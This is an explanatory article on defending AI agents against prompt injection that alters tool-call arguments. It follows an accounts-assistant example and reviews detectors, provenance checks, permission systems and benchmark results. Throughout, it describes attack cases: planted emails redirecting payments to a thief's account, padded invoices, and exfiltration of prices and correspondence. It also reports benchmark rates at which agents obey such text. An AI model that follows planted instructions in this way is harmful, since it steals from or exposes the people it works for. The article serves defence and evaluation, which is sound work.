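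In the mismatched runs, each value is normal on its own and only the combination is wrong. In one, the agent sent a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division. The model GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of the 150 mismatched purchases without the learned rules and 130 with them. Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, found only 64 with the rules, so the choice of model matters too.

But a language model can recognise a mismatch between an item and a division from the meaning of the words, whereas an eight-digit number has no meaning that connects it to Harlow Print. Checking that pair requires the firm's list of accounts, and TraceAegis provides no evidence about how well such a list works.

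Liu and colleagues also tested the detector at a technology company whose staff attacked their own agent, which looked for software vulnerabilities. The detector found 132 of 140 abnormal runs (94.3%). The attacks either moved the agent's report ahead of a verification step or replaced an ordinary web address with a script that opened an outside connection. Neither kind of attack changed a recipient or an amount, and a simple format mask would probably catch the script.

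The monitoring software company Datadog describes similar limits in the summary of a conference talk. Its researchers compared the number, order and variety of tool calls across 656 runs of three Claude models. Every run they flagged on well-defined tasks was a real case of misbehaviour, but the method failed on vague tasks, and 30% of the misbehaving runs looked normal until someone compared the outputs. The method ignored the calls' arguments, so a payment with only the account number changed would have looked normal.

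### The limit on any detector

Some injected values are hard to detect however good the statistics are, because normal calls contain the same values. The total variation distance measures how much two sets of values differ:

d = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here P(v) is the share of normal calls that carry the value v, and Q(v) is the share of injected calls that carry it. The distance d is 0 if normal and injected calls have the same distribution of values, and 1 if they have no values in common.

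Any check on a value amounts to a list of values to flag. The check's detection rate is the share of injected calls with a value on the list, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal calls with a value on it. Since d is the largest difference that any list can achieve,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ d

If d is 0.2 and the firm accepts false alarms on 1% of calls, it can detect at most 21% of injected values. The AUROC can't exceed ½ + d − d²/2, which is 0.68 when d is 0.2.

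The table shows an invented example for `amount` in which d is 0.2.

| Amount | Normal payments | Injected payments |
|---|---|---|
| Under £500 | 30% | 20% |
| £500 to £1,000 | 35% | 25% |
| £1,000 to £1,500 | 25% | 25% |
| £1,500 to £5,000 | 9% | 21% |
| Over £5,000 | 1% | 9% |

Flagging every payment over £5,000 catches 9% of injected payments and 1% of normal ones. Flagging every payment over £1,500 catches 30% of injected payments and 10% of normal ones, and this 20-point difference is the largest the formula allows. At a 1% false alarm rate, the formula therefore allows a detection rate of up to 21%, but the best check on these amounts reaches only 9%.

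The same formula doesn't limit detection much for `account_number`. If two in 3,000 of the firm's payments go to new accounts and a thief's account is always new, then flagging new accounts catches every theft and wrongly flags only 0.07% of normal payments, so the distance is at least 0.999.

The limit applies only to the information the check uses, so adding information, such as the purchase order for an invoice, can help where a better formula for the same amounts can't.

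### A known recipient

In one of Sequeira and colleagues' simulated workplaces, some users ask the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In other runs, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and planted text makes it send a message the attacker wrote to the same address. An allowlist of addresses therefore can't block the attack without also breaking the legitimate tasks.

Sequeira and colleagues use this example to explain the results of Progent, a defence that relies on such lists. In their test, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of normal runs finish. Their own system blocks the message to Lily because it also checks where the address came from and what the user asked for.

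A profile that groups calls by task might catch this attack, since a request to delete an event rarely leads to an email. It would miss the attack if the user had asked for an email to Lily and the planted text had changed only the message.

The accounts assistant has the same weakness. Planted text could get it to send Harlow Print's prices to a rival printer that the firm also uses. The firm has written to this address many times, so both the address and its domain would pass the checks. The only remaining clues might be an attachment of a kind the rival doesn't normally receive, or the rival being added to an existing conversation.

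### A real bill with a new account

Sequeira and colleagues also consider a user who tells an agent to pay the bill in a file called `bills.txt`. The file contains an account number that the agent has never used. A profile flags the payment even though the user asked for it.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the file saying that the money should go to a different account. That account number is also new, so the profile gives both payments the same score. The language model in Agent-Sentry can often tell the two apart, because the added line gives an instruction where the file should only describe a bill. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

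How much this matters depends on the agent's job. The accounts assistant handles a changed account only about twice a year. A household assistant might pay 200 bills a year, 60 of them to plumbers, schools and shops it has never paid before. Flagging every new account would stop 30% of its legitimate payments, so d would be at most 0.7 for a check that tests only whether an account is new.

### An amount within the usual range

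*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted entry, labelled as a correction, gives a false total for the dinner. The agent chooses the right tool and the right colleague, but sends the wrong amount because it correctly halves the false total.

A profile is of little help here because dinner prices vary, as do many invoice amounts. The seven Harlow Print invoices used earlier range from £420 to £1,480. The table shows the results of both versions of the amount check after each invoice is increased by the same proportion.

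| Change to every invoice | Flagged on a log scale | Flagged on an ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 50% more | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Doubled | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Ten times as much | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The firm makes 75 payments a year to Harlow Print, of about £950 each. If someone added 20% to every payment, the firm would lose around £14,000 a year and this check would not raise an alarm.

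A range check can miss a small change even to a fixed charge. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, 50.0. The planted text changes it to 51.0. A range check with a minimum spread of 5% would accept the new amount. Requiring an exact match with earlier Spotify payments would catch the change, but would also raise an alarm whenever Spotify changed its price.

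### Harm in free text

Message bodies, file contents and web addresses can carry almost anything, and Sequeira and colleagues leave them out of their allowlist.

In another example from Gong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to write a public workshop announcement from planning notes, leaving out private contact details. The notes put the workshop at 10 a.m. in Room 3. Planted text could make the agent write 11 a.m. or add the organiser's private phone number. If the agent emailed the announcement, the recipients, subject and length could all be normal.

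A gateway can catch some of this by extracting the parts of a message that it can compare with records. For example, before the accounts assistant emails a customer, the gateway can check that any bank details in the message are the firm's own and search for employees' phone numbers. But it can't check workshop times, because it has no list of correct ones, or a false sentence such as "the order is cancelled", which contains nothing to look up.

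Free text is also difficult to test. Gong and colleagues leave free-text arguments out when they check whether an injected tool call matches the attacker's goal. They use a language model to judge written answers, and it agreed with a majority of three human experts in 91% to 93% of the reviewed cases. That is accurate enough to compare models, but a firm that used such a judge on every outgoing email could still get many false alarms.

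### How often agents accept changed values

The misses matter more because tests suggest that many agents accept the attacker's values. Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench to measure this. It extends AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces, and covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

FactAuthBench has 144 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same user request, but only one contains the attacker's text. The attacker can write things like email bodies, reviews and notes on transactions, but can't change the user's request, the tools or protected records such as a stored payee.

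| Model without added defences | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| GPT-4o | 57.64% | 81.94% | 27.78% |

These percentages correspond to 134 and 83 successful attacks. Qwen3.6-27B is a fairly small model and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result shows how the best current models would do. Wang and colleagues also tested several defences on the same cases, including one of their own that traces the source of each value.

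Gong and colleagues tested more recent models on their benchmark, NTBench. They take the correct next step in a task and have a language model propose a similar step that is wrong or harmful and write an instruction to inject. For comparison, they use ordinary injections that ask for something unrelated to the task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in AgentDojo.

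| Model | Unrelated action | Similar but incorrect step | Similar but harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Every model was more likely to follow an instruction close to the user's task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the incorrect steps succeeded about 14 times as often as the unrelated actions. This supports the earlier suspicion that success rates for ordinary injections understate the risk of a changed argument.

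The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gong and colleagues judged unrelated actions by their effect on the simulated workplace, but judged most of the similar steps by whether the agent made the matching tool call. Some of the similar steps call a different tool from the one the user's request needs, for example to delete a code repository the user wanted to mark as a favourite. The researchers also switched the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it to low, so the same models may do better in normal use.

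The incorrect steps include some fairly harmless ones, such as scheduling a payment a day late, which may be why they succeeded more often than the harmful steps. The attacks were also plain instructions, not disguised or adapted to a particular model. NTBench doesn't test whether a false statement about a supplier's bank details would work better or worse.

### How to test a profile

Neither benchmark in its current form can test a parameter profile, because building a profile requires hundreds of earlier calls by the same agent. A firm with a call log can use the weaknesses in these studies to design its own test.

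All versions of a request, including paraphrases, should go in the same set, either training or test. Sequeira and colleagues split their 3,734 reworded requests this way, so the system couldn't train on one wording of a task and be tested on another.

A profile needs a second test because it is meant to record the firm's regular suppliers. If the test contained only unfamiliar suppliers, nearly every payment would cause a false alarm. The firm should measure false alarms on held-out recent calls, as it does when setting thresholds. Anything it tunes on examples of attacks, such as the weights of different checks, should be tested on separate tasks.

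The test should include requests written in a different style. Agent-Sentry flagged 3.6% of normal runs on the benchmark its developers created, but 35.6% of runs from the two older benchmarks, partly because users in those benchmarks tended to leave details such as the account number for the agent to find in a file. A firm's employees may also start to write shorter requests once they trust the assistant, so the test should include some of these.

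**Change one argument and keep the intended action.** The firm can copy a real call from the test period, replace one value and score the copy. This requires neither an agent nor a working attack, so it is cheap to repeat. It measures only whether the check catches a bad value, and the firm needs a test like FactAuthBench to learn how often the agent would produce one. The changes should range from obvious to subtle:

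| Parameter | Values to try |
|---|---|
| `to` | An address at a new company; a known contact who has nothing to do with the task |
| `account_number` | A new account; another supplier's account |
| `amount` | 10% more; 50% more; ten times as much |
| `invoice_id` | An invoice already paid; another supplier's invoice |
| `body` | Different bank details; a different date or price |

Someone should confirm that each changed value is wrong. Gong and colleagues had experts review 300 of their altered agent steps, and the experts found that 2% of the supposedly incorrect steps were not incorrect and 8% of the supposedly harmful ones were not harmful.

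If the firm tests its agent against planted text, it should run each task with and without the text, as Wang and colleagues do, and use the same model for both runs. Any difference then comes from the attack and not from a model's writing style. If the agent makes the same mistake without the planted text, that case should not count as a successful attack.

Evaluations should count only alarms that come in time. Sequeira and colleagues count an attack as blocked only if their system stops the run at or before the injected action.

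Detection rates should be reported separately for each parameter, because the overall rate depends on how many test cases each parameter has. If a check catches all of 100 new account numbers and none of 100 padded amounts, its overall detection rate is 50%, which describes neither result. With 900 account numbers and 100 amounts, the same check would score 90%.

Each detection rate should also be reported with the false alarm rate at the same threshold and the number of cases tested. If a check catches all of 59 independent test values, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such values. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%, the firm needs 299 test values without a miss. Variations on a single invoice aren't independent, so the firm should spread the test values across many suppliers and employees.

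## Checking where a value came from and who may set it

A parameter profile gives a value the same score wherever the agent found it. Suppose the accounts assistant is about to pay Harlow Print at account 66120394, which the firm has never used. Whether the payment is likely to be a theft depends on where the number came from:

| Where the agent found 66120394 | Who could have put it there | Sensible response |
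|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee | Have a second person confirm it |
| The supplier register | Finance staff who may edit the register | Confirm it if the entry is new |
| The body of an email | Anyone who knows the firm's address | Hold the payment |

This record of a value's origin is called its provenance. In a real firm, the first row may be unsafe because the employee may have copied the number from the same false email. Research on agents usually assumes that the user is trustworthy, which would rule out this risk.

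### Tracing a value

The gateway receives every tool result, and the agent's software can pass it the user's request, so it can search both sources for the number in the pending call. This works well for an eight-digit account number, which is unlikely to match by chance, but badly for short values, because an amount of 12 could match a date or a quantity. It also fails for calculated values, since half the total of a restaurant bill may not appear on the bill.

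A matching number can also be misleading. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influences an agent's decision from evidence that supports it. For example, an email might persuade the assistant that another company now collects Harlow Print's payments. If the assistant then looks up that company in the register, the account number will come from a trusted record, but the email will have determined which record.

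*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a benchmark for tracing this kind of influence, with 400 scenarios from 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content reaches or affects a later action. The agent may copy the content word for word, reword it over several steps, let it influence a decision, or carry it into another session. A search for exact matches reliably detects only word-for-word copies, so the gateway should still check that the account belongs to the payee on the invoice.

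### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, combines provenance with a list of known values. It has the agent report the source of each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software adds fields for this report to every tool's schema and removes them before the tool runs. Each action goes through up to three checks.

The first is a classifier that estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features:

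| Group | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | 5 | How many retrieval calls came before the action |
| Sources of arguments | 5 | The share of arguments that came from untrusted content |
| Sensitive arguments | 6 | How many sensitive values are missing from the user's request |
| Matching text | 1 | How many values appear word for word in untrusted content |

The classifier decides clear cases itself, using the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.66 mentioned earlier. None of its features records whether a value is usual for the agent, so Harlow Print's real account and a thief's account could have the same features if both came from an email.

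Actions that fall between the two thresholds are checked against the allowlist of values from earlier benign runs. Being on the list is not enough for a value to pass if it came from an untrusted source in the current run.

A language model judges whatever is left. It receives the user's request, the pending call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls, and excerpts from the untrusted content. It decides whether each value came from ordinary content, such as the total on a bill, or from a passage containing instructions to the agent. A polite notice of new bank details contains no instructions, so the judge might well allow the injected payment in the running example.

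The classifier settled 96.1% of decisions, the judge 3.1%, and the allowlist the rest. However, the judge did nearly as well by itself. With a carefully written prompt, it allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, compared with 96.4% and 96.8% for the full system. The other checks mainly improved speed, cutting the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. They also make the firm less dependent on the judge's prompt. With a vaguer prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

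Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the classifier with eleven simple tests, such as whether every sensitive value appears in the user's request. It searches labelled runs for combinations of test results that occurred only in benign calls or only in malicious ones. The next table compares the two versions. The original tasks come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

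| Test | First check | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, cross-validated | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| | Simple tests | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Original tasks, fitted only on its own benchmark | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| | Simple tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks, cross-validated | Classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| | Simple tests | 87.1% | 93.2% |
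| Original tasks, fitted and tested on the same runs | Simple tests | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's summary gives the last row, 95.1% and 94.3%, as the main result. Sequeira and colleagues justify this test by noting that rival defences use policies written with full knowledge of the benchmark. That may make the comparison fairer, but results on runs the system has already seen don't measure how it would handle new ones. The cross-validated 87.1% is a better guide to that, and the 64.4% reflects the unfamiliar style of request discussed earlier.

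Like Zavrak's detectors, Agent-Sentry also needs examples of attacks. Its developers had 2,081 successful injections to learn from, along with 3,299 benign runs.

Relying on the agent to report its own sources is another weakness, because planted text that misleads it about a payment could also mislead it about where the account number came from. Agent-Sentry partly corrects for this by searching untrusted content for each value and treating any source it can't identify as untrusted. For copied values like account numbers, the accounts assistant's gateway can avoid the problem by doing the search itself and ignoring the agent's report.

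### Different rules for different parameters

Blocking every value from an email would make the accounts assistant useless, because invoices arrive by email. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but should not affect who receives it. A rule that allows or blocks the whole call either stops the task or lets text on the page determine the recipient.

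The PACT system gives each parameter one of six roles. For example, a recipient or bank account is a target, while a message body is content. Each role sets a minimum trust level for its values. From most to least trusted, the levels are trusted constants, the user, ordinary tool output and external content. When the agent combines values, the result gets the lowest trust level among them, so a total that includes one figure from an email counts as external content.

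When given the correct roles and sources, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. In practice, software has to work out both, and on 20 real MCP tools it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. The check itself takes less than 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack against the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, and agents using those models completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks. The same agents completed about 30% with CaMeL, a stricter defence, and 46.4% to 59.8% with no defence. The attack results are limited evidence of PACT's security, because the reported rates correspond to 27 attacks per model, of which only one to three succeeded without a defence.

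Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for a week on 280 calls across 15 tools. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 20%.

### AuthorityFlow

PACT's rules belong to the tool and stay the same for every task. AuthorityFlow, which Wang and colleagues designed to stop parameter poisoning, works out new rules from each user request. The same email might be allowed to set the time of a meeting the user wants to attend but not the destination of a payment. The system has three stages:

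1. **Decide which source may set which fact.** AuthorityFlow splits each tool result into parts that different people control, such as an email's body and the fields that the mail system fills in. It rates each part's trust as high, low or unknown, and ignores any claim in the text to be official. A language model then uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to decide which parts may establish which facts. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it looks at the arguments, so that nobody can adjust them later to justify a suspicious value.
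2. **Trace each argument.** It lists the facts that the argument depends on and finds the evidence for each. For an account number, these might include which supplier sent the invoice and which account that supplier uses.
3. **Apply two tests to each fact.** The evidence must support the fact, and its source must have permission to establish it. The call runs only if every fact behind every important argument passes both tests.

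Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay INV-20418, and the supplier register still lists Harlow Print's account as 40718825. The checks on the injected payment could look like this:

| Fact | Evidence | Does it support the fact? | May it establish the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-20418 is from Harlow Print | Accounting system | Yes | Yes |
| The firm owes £1,184.50 | Purchase order | Yes | Yes |
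| Harlow Print's account is 66120394 | Email body | Yes | No |
| Harlow Print's account is 66120394 | Supplier register | No | Yes |

The last two rows show why both tests are necessary. The email contains the new account number but has no authority over bank details, and the register, which has that authority, contains a different number.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each part by removing it, using Qwen3.6-27B as the agent:

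| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 9.03% | 82.64% |
| Without the test of the source's permission | 62.50% | 86.81% |
| Without the test of the evidence | 28.47% | 84.03% |
| Without tracing | 11.81% | 56.94% |
| Without permissions specific to the task | 7.64% | 59.72% |

Checking whether a source was allowed to set a value did the most to stop attacks. Tracing where values came from and using task-specific permissions mainly kept the system from blocking legitimate calls. With fixed ratings for each source, the system stopped slightly more attacks but completed 33 fewer of the 144 tasks.

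The result also depends on which model does the checking. Attack success rose to 15.28% when GPT-4o replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the checker, and to 24.31% when Llama-3.3-70B did. Wang and colleagues suggest that using different models for the agent and the checker may be part of the reason, but their other results make this less convincing. AuthorityFlow cut the number of successful attacks from 83 to 8 when GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen the checker, and from 134 to 13 when Qwen did both jobs, a drop of about 90% in each case. Qwen may simply be better at this kind of checking.

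### Other defences against changed arguments

Wang and colleagues tested seven other defences on FactAuthBench, their benchmark of 144 paired cases. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded, and "tasks" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Method | Qwen: attacks | Qwen: tasks | GPT-4o: attacks | GPT-4o: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.06% | 90.28% | 57.64% | 81.94% |
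| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 72.22% | 91.67% | 52.08% | 83.33% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 69.44% | 92.36% | 59.72% | 84.72% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the request masked and compares its calls | 79.17% | 86.81% | 43.06% | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | Replays the run to see whether outside text caused a call | 73.61% | 86.11% | 46.53% | 76.39% |
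| IPIGuard | Plans how the tool calls depend on each other | 47.92% | 70.83% | 67.36% | 81.94% |
| DRIFT | Plans the calls and their arguments | 39.58% | 86.11% | 37.50% | 79.86% |
| CaMeL | Plans the calls and tracks the source of every value | 0.69% | 43.75% | 2.08% | 39.58% |
| AuthorityFlow | Checks who may set each value | 9.03% | 82.64% | 5.56% | 73.61% |

Defences that look for planted instructions unsurprisingly did poorly, because the attacker only has to supply a false fact. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded slightly more often with spotlighting or IPIGuard than with no defence.

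CaMeL was the most secure. With Qwen, it let through one attack but completed only 63 ordinary tasks, while AuthorityFlow let through 13 attacks and completed 119 tasks. AuthorityFlow's advantage may be smaller in practice, because its developers also built the benchmark and ran the other defences in their official or default configurations. With 144 cases, AuthorityFlow's true attack success rate on similar tasks could be from about 5% to 15%.

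AuthorityFlow could also disrupt the accounts assistant's ordinary work. Without an attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed 7.6 percentage points fewer benchmark tasks than the undefended agent. The same loss on 3,000 payments a year would be about 230 payments, more than twice the firm's budget of 104 alarms. The firm would probably lose fewer, because its invoice payments vary less than the benchmark's tasks.

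Stopping an attack can still leave the user's task unfinished. With Qwen, AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of the tasks under attack. When Wang and colleagues added a step that proposes a corrected value and checks it again, this rose to 58.33% with no increase in successful attacks. For the accounts assistant, the correction would be to pay Harlow Print at the account in the register.

### Rules and plans made in advance

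Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT restrict what an agent may do without learning from its past calls.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for rules about tools and their arguments. In a simplified form of it, a rule for the accounts assistant could be:

```
allow pay_invoice when
    payee == "Harlow Print Ltd" and
    account_number == "40718825" and
    amount <= 1500
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A firm can write permanent rules by hand, while a language model writes temporary ones for each request and updates them as the agent learns more. A program called a solver compares each update with the old rules. The update needs approval if it allows any call that the old rules did not. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

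On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% when every update was approved automatically and to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

The solver checks whether the rules have become looser, which doesn't guarantee that they contain the right values. Suppose the first rule allows a payment to Harlow Print at any account, because the employee didn't specify one. If the model then reads the false email and limits the rule to account 66120394, the new rule allows fewer calls, so it takes effect without approval. The firm could prevent this with a permanent rule listing the account on file for each supplier.

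Someone has to write such rules and keep them current. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Sequeira and colleagues' results illustrate this. With their policies, Progent let 93.7% of benign runs finish on the original benchmark tasks but only 69.2% on their larger set, where the rate for the travel agent was 9.0%. Better policies might have let more benign runs finish.

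In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model sees only the user's request and plans the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. A second model extracts values from emails and web pages but can't change the plan. CaMeL tracks the source of each value and checks it against a policy before the call runs.

This is very secure but inflexible. In the tests by Sequeira and colleagues, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of benign runs finish. A run took 26.6 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 for Progent or Agent-Sentry. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks because it couldn't turn them into a complete plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests on the grounds that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks.

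*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the agent to a plan while allowing the plan to change. One model writes the expected sequence of calls and a checklist for the arguments of each. If the agent departs from the sequence, it may still read data, but a second model checks whether any action with side effects fits the user's request. A third model removes suspicious instructions from tool results.

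The table shows the effect of adding each part, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.67% | 63.55% |
| Fixed plan | 2.14% | 43.22% |
| Plan with adjustments | 5.41% | 58.48% |
| Adjustable plan and removal of instructions | 1.35% | 57.29% |

Fixing the plan lowered the task completion rate by about 20 percentage points, and letting the plan change recovered most of that loss. Fixed plans succeeded much less often on tasks with three or more steps.

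DRIFT is much worse at stopping attacks that change arguments. With GPT-4o, 1.7% of the ordinary attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 37.5% of those on FactAuthBench. This is probably because DRIFT's checklist can compare an argument only with what the user said. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, DRIFT can catch a change to New York, but if the user just asks the agent to pay a bill, the checklist has no account number to compare against.

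Requests that leave the agent to find some arguments itself are common in benchmarks. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user specified. In 30 of them, the agent had to find at least one argument itself, and in another 12 it also had to work out which action to take. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that, with every defence it compared on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended.

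All three defences also cost more to run because they use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues counted 0.82 million tokens for the undefended agent, 2.37 million for DRIFT, 2.60 million for Progent and 6.09 million for CaMeL.

### Learned profiles or explicit permission

Sequeira and colleagues argue for learning normal behaviour from past runs because nobody has to write policies and the method can extend to new tools. A profile also catches problems that permission checks are likely to miss. If a criminal phones the finance department and persuades someone to change Harlow Print's entry in the register, the false account number then comes from an authorised source, but the profile would still flag it as new.

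Supporters of explicit permission can reply that frequent use doesn't make a value right for the current task, as the example of Lily's email address showed. A profile can't distinguish a supplier's real change of bank from a theft, whereas a permission rule at least requires the new account number to come from an approved source. Permission rules also work from the first day and don't need a clean history of calls.

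Defenders of profiles reasonably answer that a person or a model has to write the rules. Handwritten rules go out of date, and models make mistakes when they write or apply them. PACT's software identified the wrong source for nearly a quarter of the values it checked on real tools. AuthorityFlow's performance varied considerably with the choice of model.

How much this matters depends on the agent. A general assistant with hundreds of tools and unpredictable requests would need a great many rules, so learning from past runs is attractive. The accounts assistant needs only a few:

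| Parameter | Who or what may set it |
|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | The user's request or the accounting system |
| `payee` | The accounting system's record of the invoice |
| `account_number` | The supplier register |
| `amount` | An invoice, if it agrees with the purchase order |
| `to` | The user's request or the firm's contact list |

A person can write this table in an afternoon, and ordinary code can enforce it without a language model. For this agent, explicit rules should be the main check on account numbers, with the profile as a second check in case the register is wrong. The profile matters more for amounts, particularly when there is no purchase order.

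Neither approach helps much with free text, because an email may legitimately supply most of a summary, and a false sentence in that summary can come from the same email as the true ones.

### An order of checks for one call

The firm can combine these methods in five steps. The table applies them to the injected payment from the running example.

| Step | Question | Injected payment |
|---|---|---|
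| Schema | Is the call valid? | Yes, the account number has eight digits |
| Profile | Is the value normal? | No, the firm has never paid this account |
| Provenance | Where did the value come from? | The body of Tuesday's email |
| Authorisation | May that source set this parameter? | No, only the supplier register may |
| Confirmation | Does a reliable person confirm it? | The approver phones Harlow Print |

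The gateway rejects a call that fails the first step. Otherwise, it should complete the next three steps even if one of them finds a problem, because the approver needs all the results. The first two steps take milliseconds, and so does an exact search for the account number. The gateway has to use a language model only for values it can't trace with that search, which avoids a delay of a second or more on most calls.

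The results of the profile and authorisation checks together determine what happens next:

| | The source may set the value | The source may not set it |
|---|---|---|
| **Known value** | Run the call | Look for the same value in an authorised source |
| **New value** | Ask for confirmation | Hold the call and investigate |

The top right cell prevents many false alarms. Suppliers usually print their account number on each invoice, so the assistant may take it from an email even when nothing is wrong. If the register lists that number for the supplier, the gateway can allow the payment.

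The injected payment belongs in the bottom right cell. If Harlow Print says on the phone that its account hasn't changed, the firm pays into account 40718825 and reports the email. If it has changed banks, a member of the finance staff updates the register. The assistant then takes the new number from the register, so the rule that emails can't set account numbers needs no exception.

The injected email, which sends supplier correspondence to `records@mail-store.example`, fails more clearly. The call has a valid format, but the recipient is new, the message is far too long, and the address came from an incoming email. The employee asked only for a summary of the inbox, which doesn't authorize the assistant to write to anyone. The gateway can block this call without asking for confirmation.

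A padded invoice is harder to detect. If the emailed invoice is for £1,421.40 instead of £1,184.50, the format is valid and the amount is well within Harlow Print's usual range. Emailed invoices are a permitted source for amounts, as long as they agree with the purchase order. If the order lists £1,184.50, the gateway holds the payment at the authorisation step. If the firm ordered the job by phone and kept no record of the price, the gateway has nothing to compare the amount with, so someone who knows the agreed price has to approve the payment.
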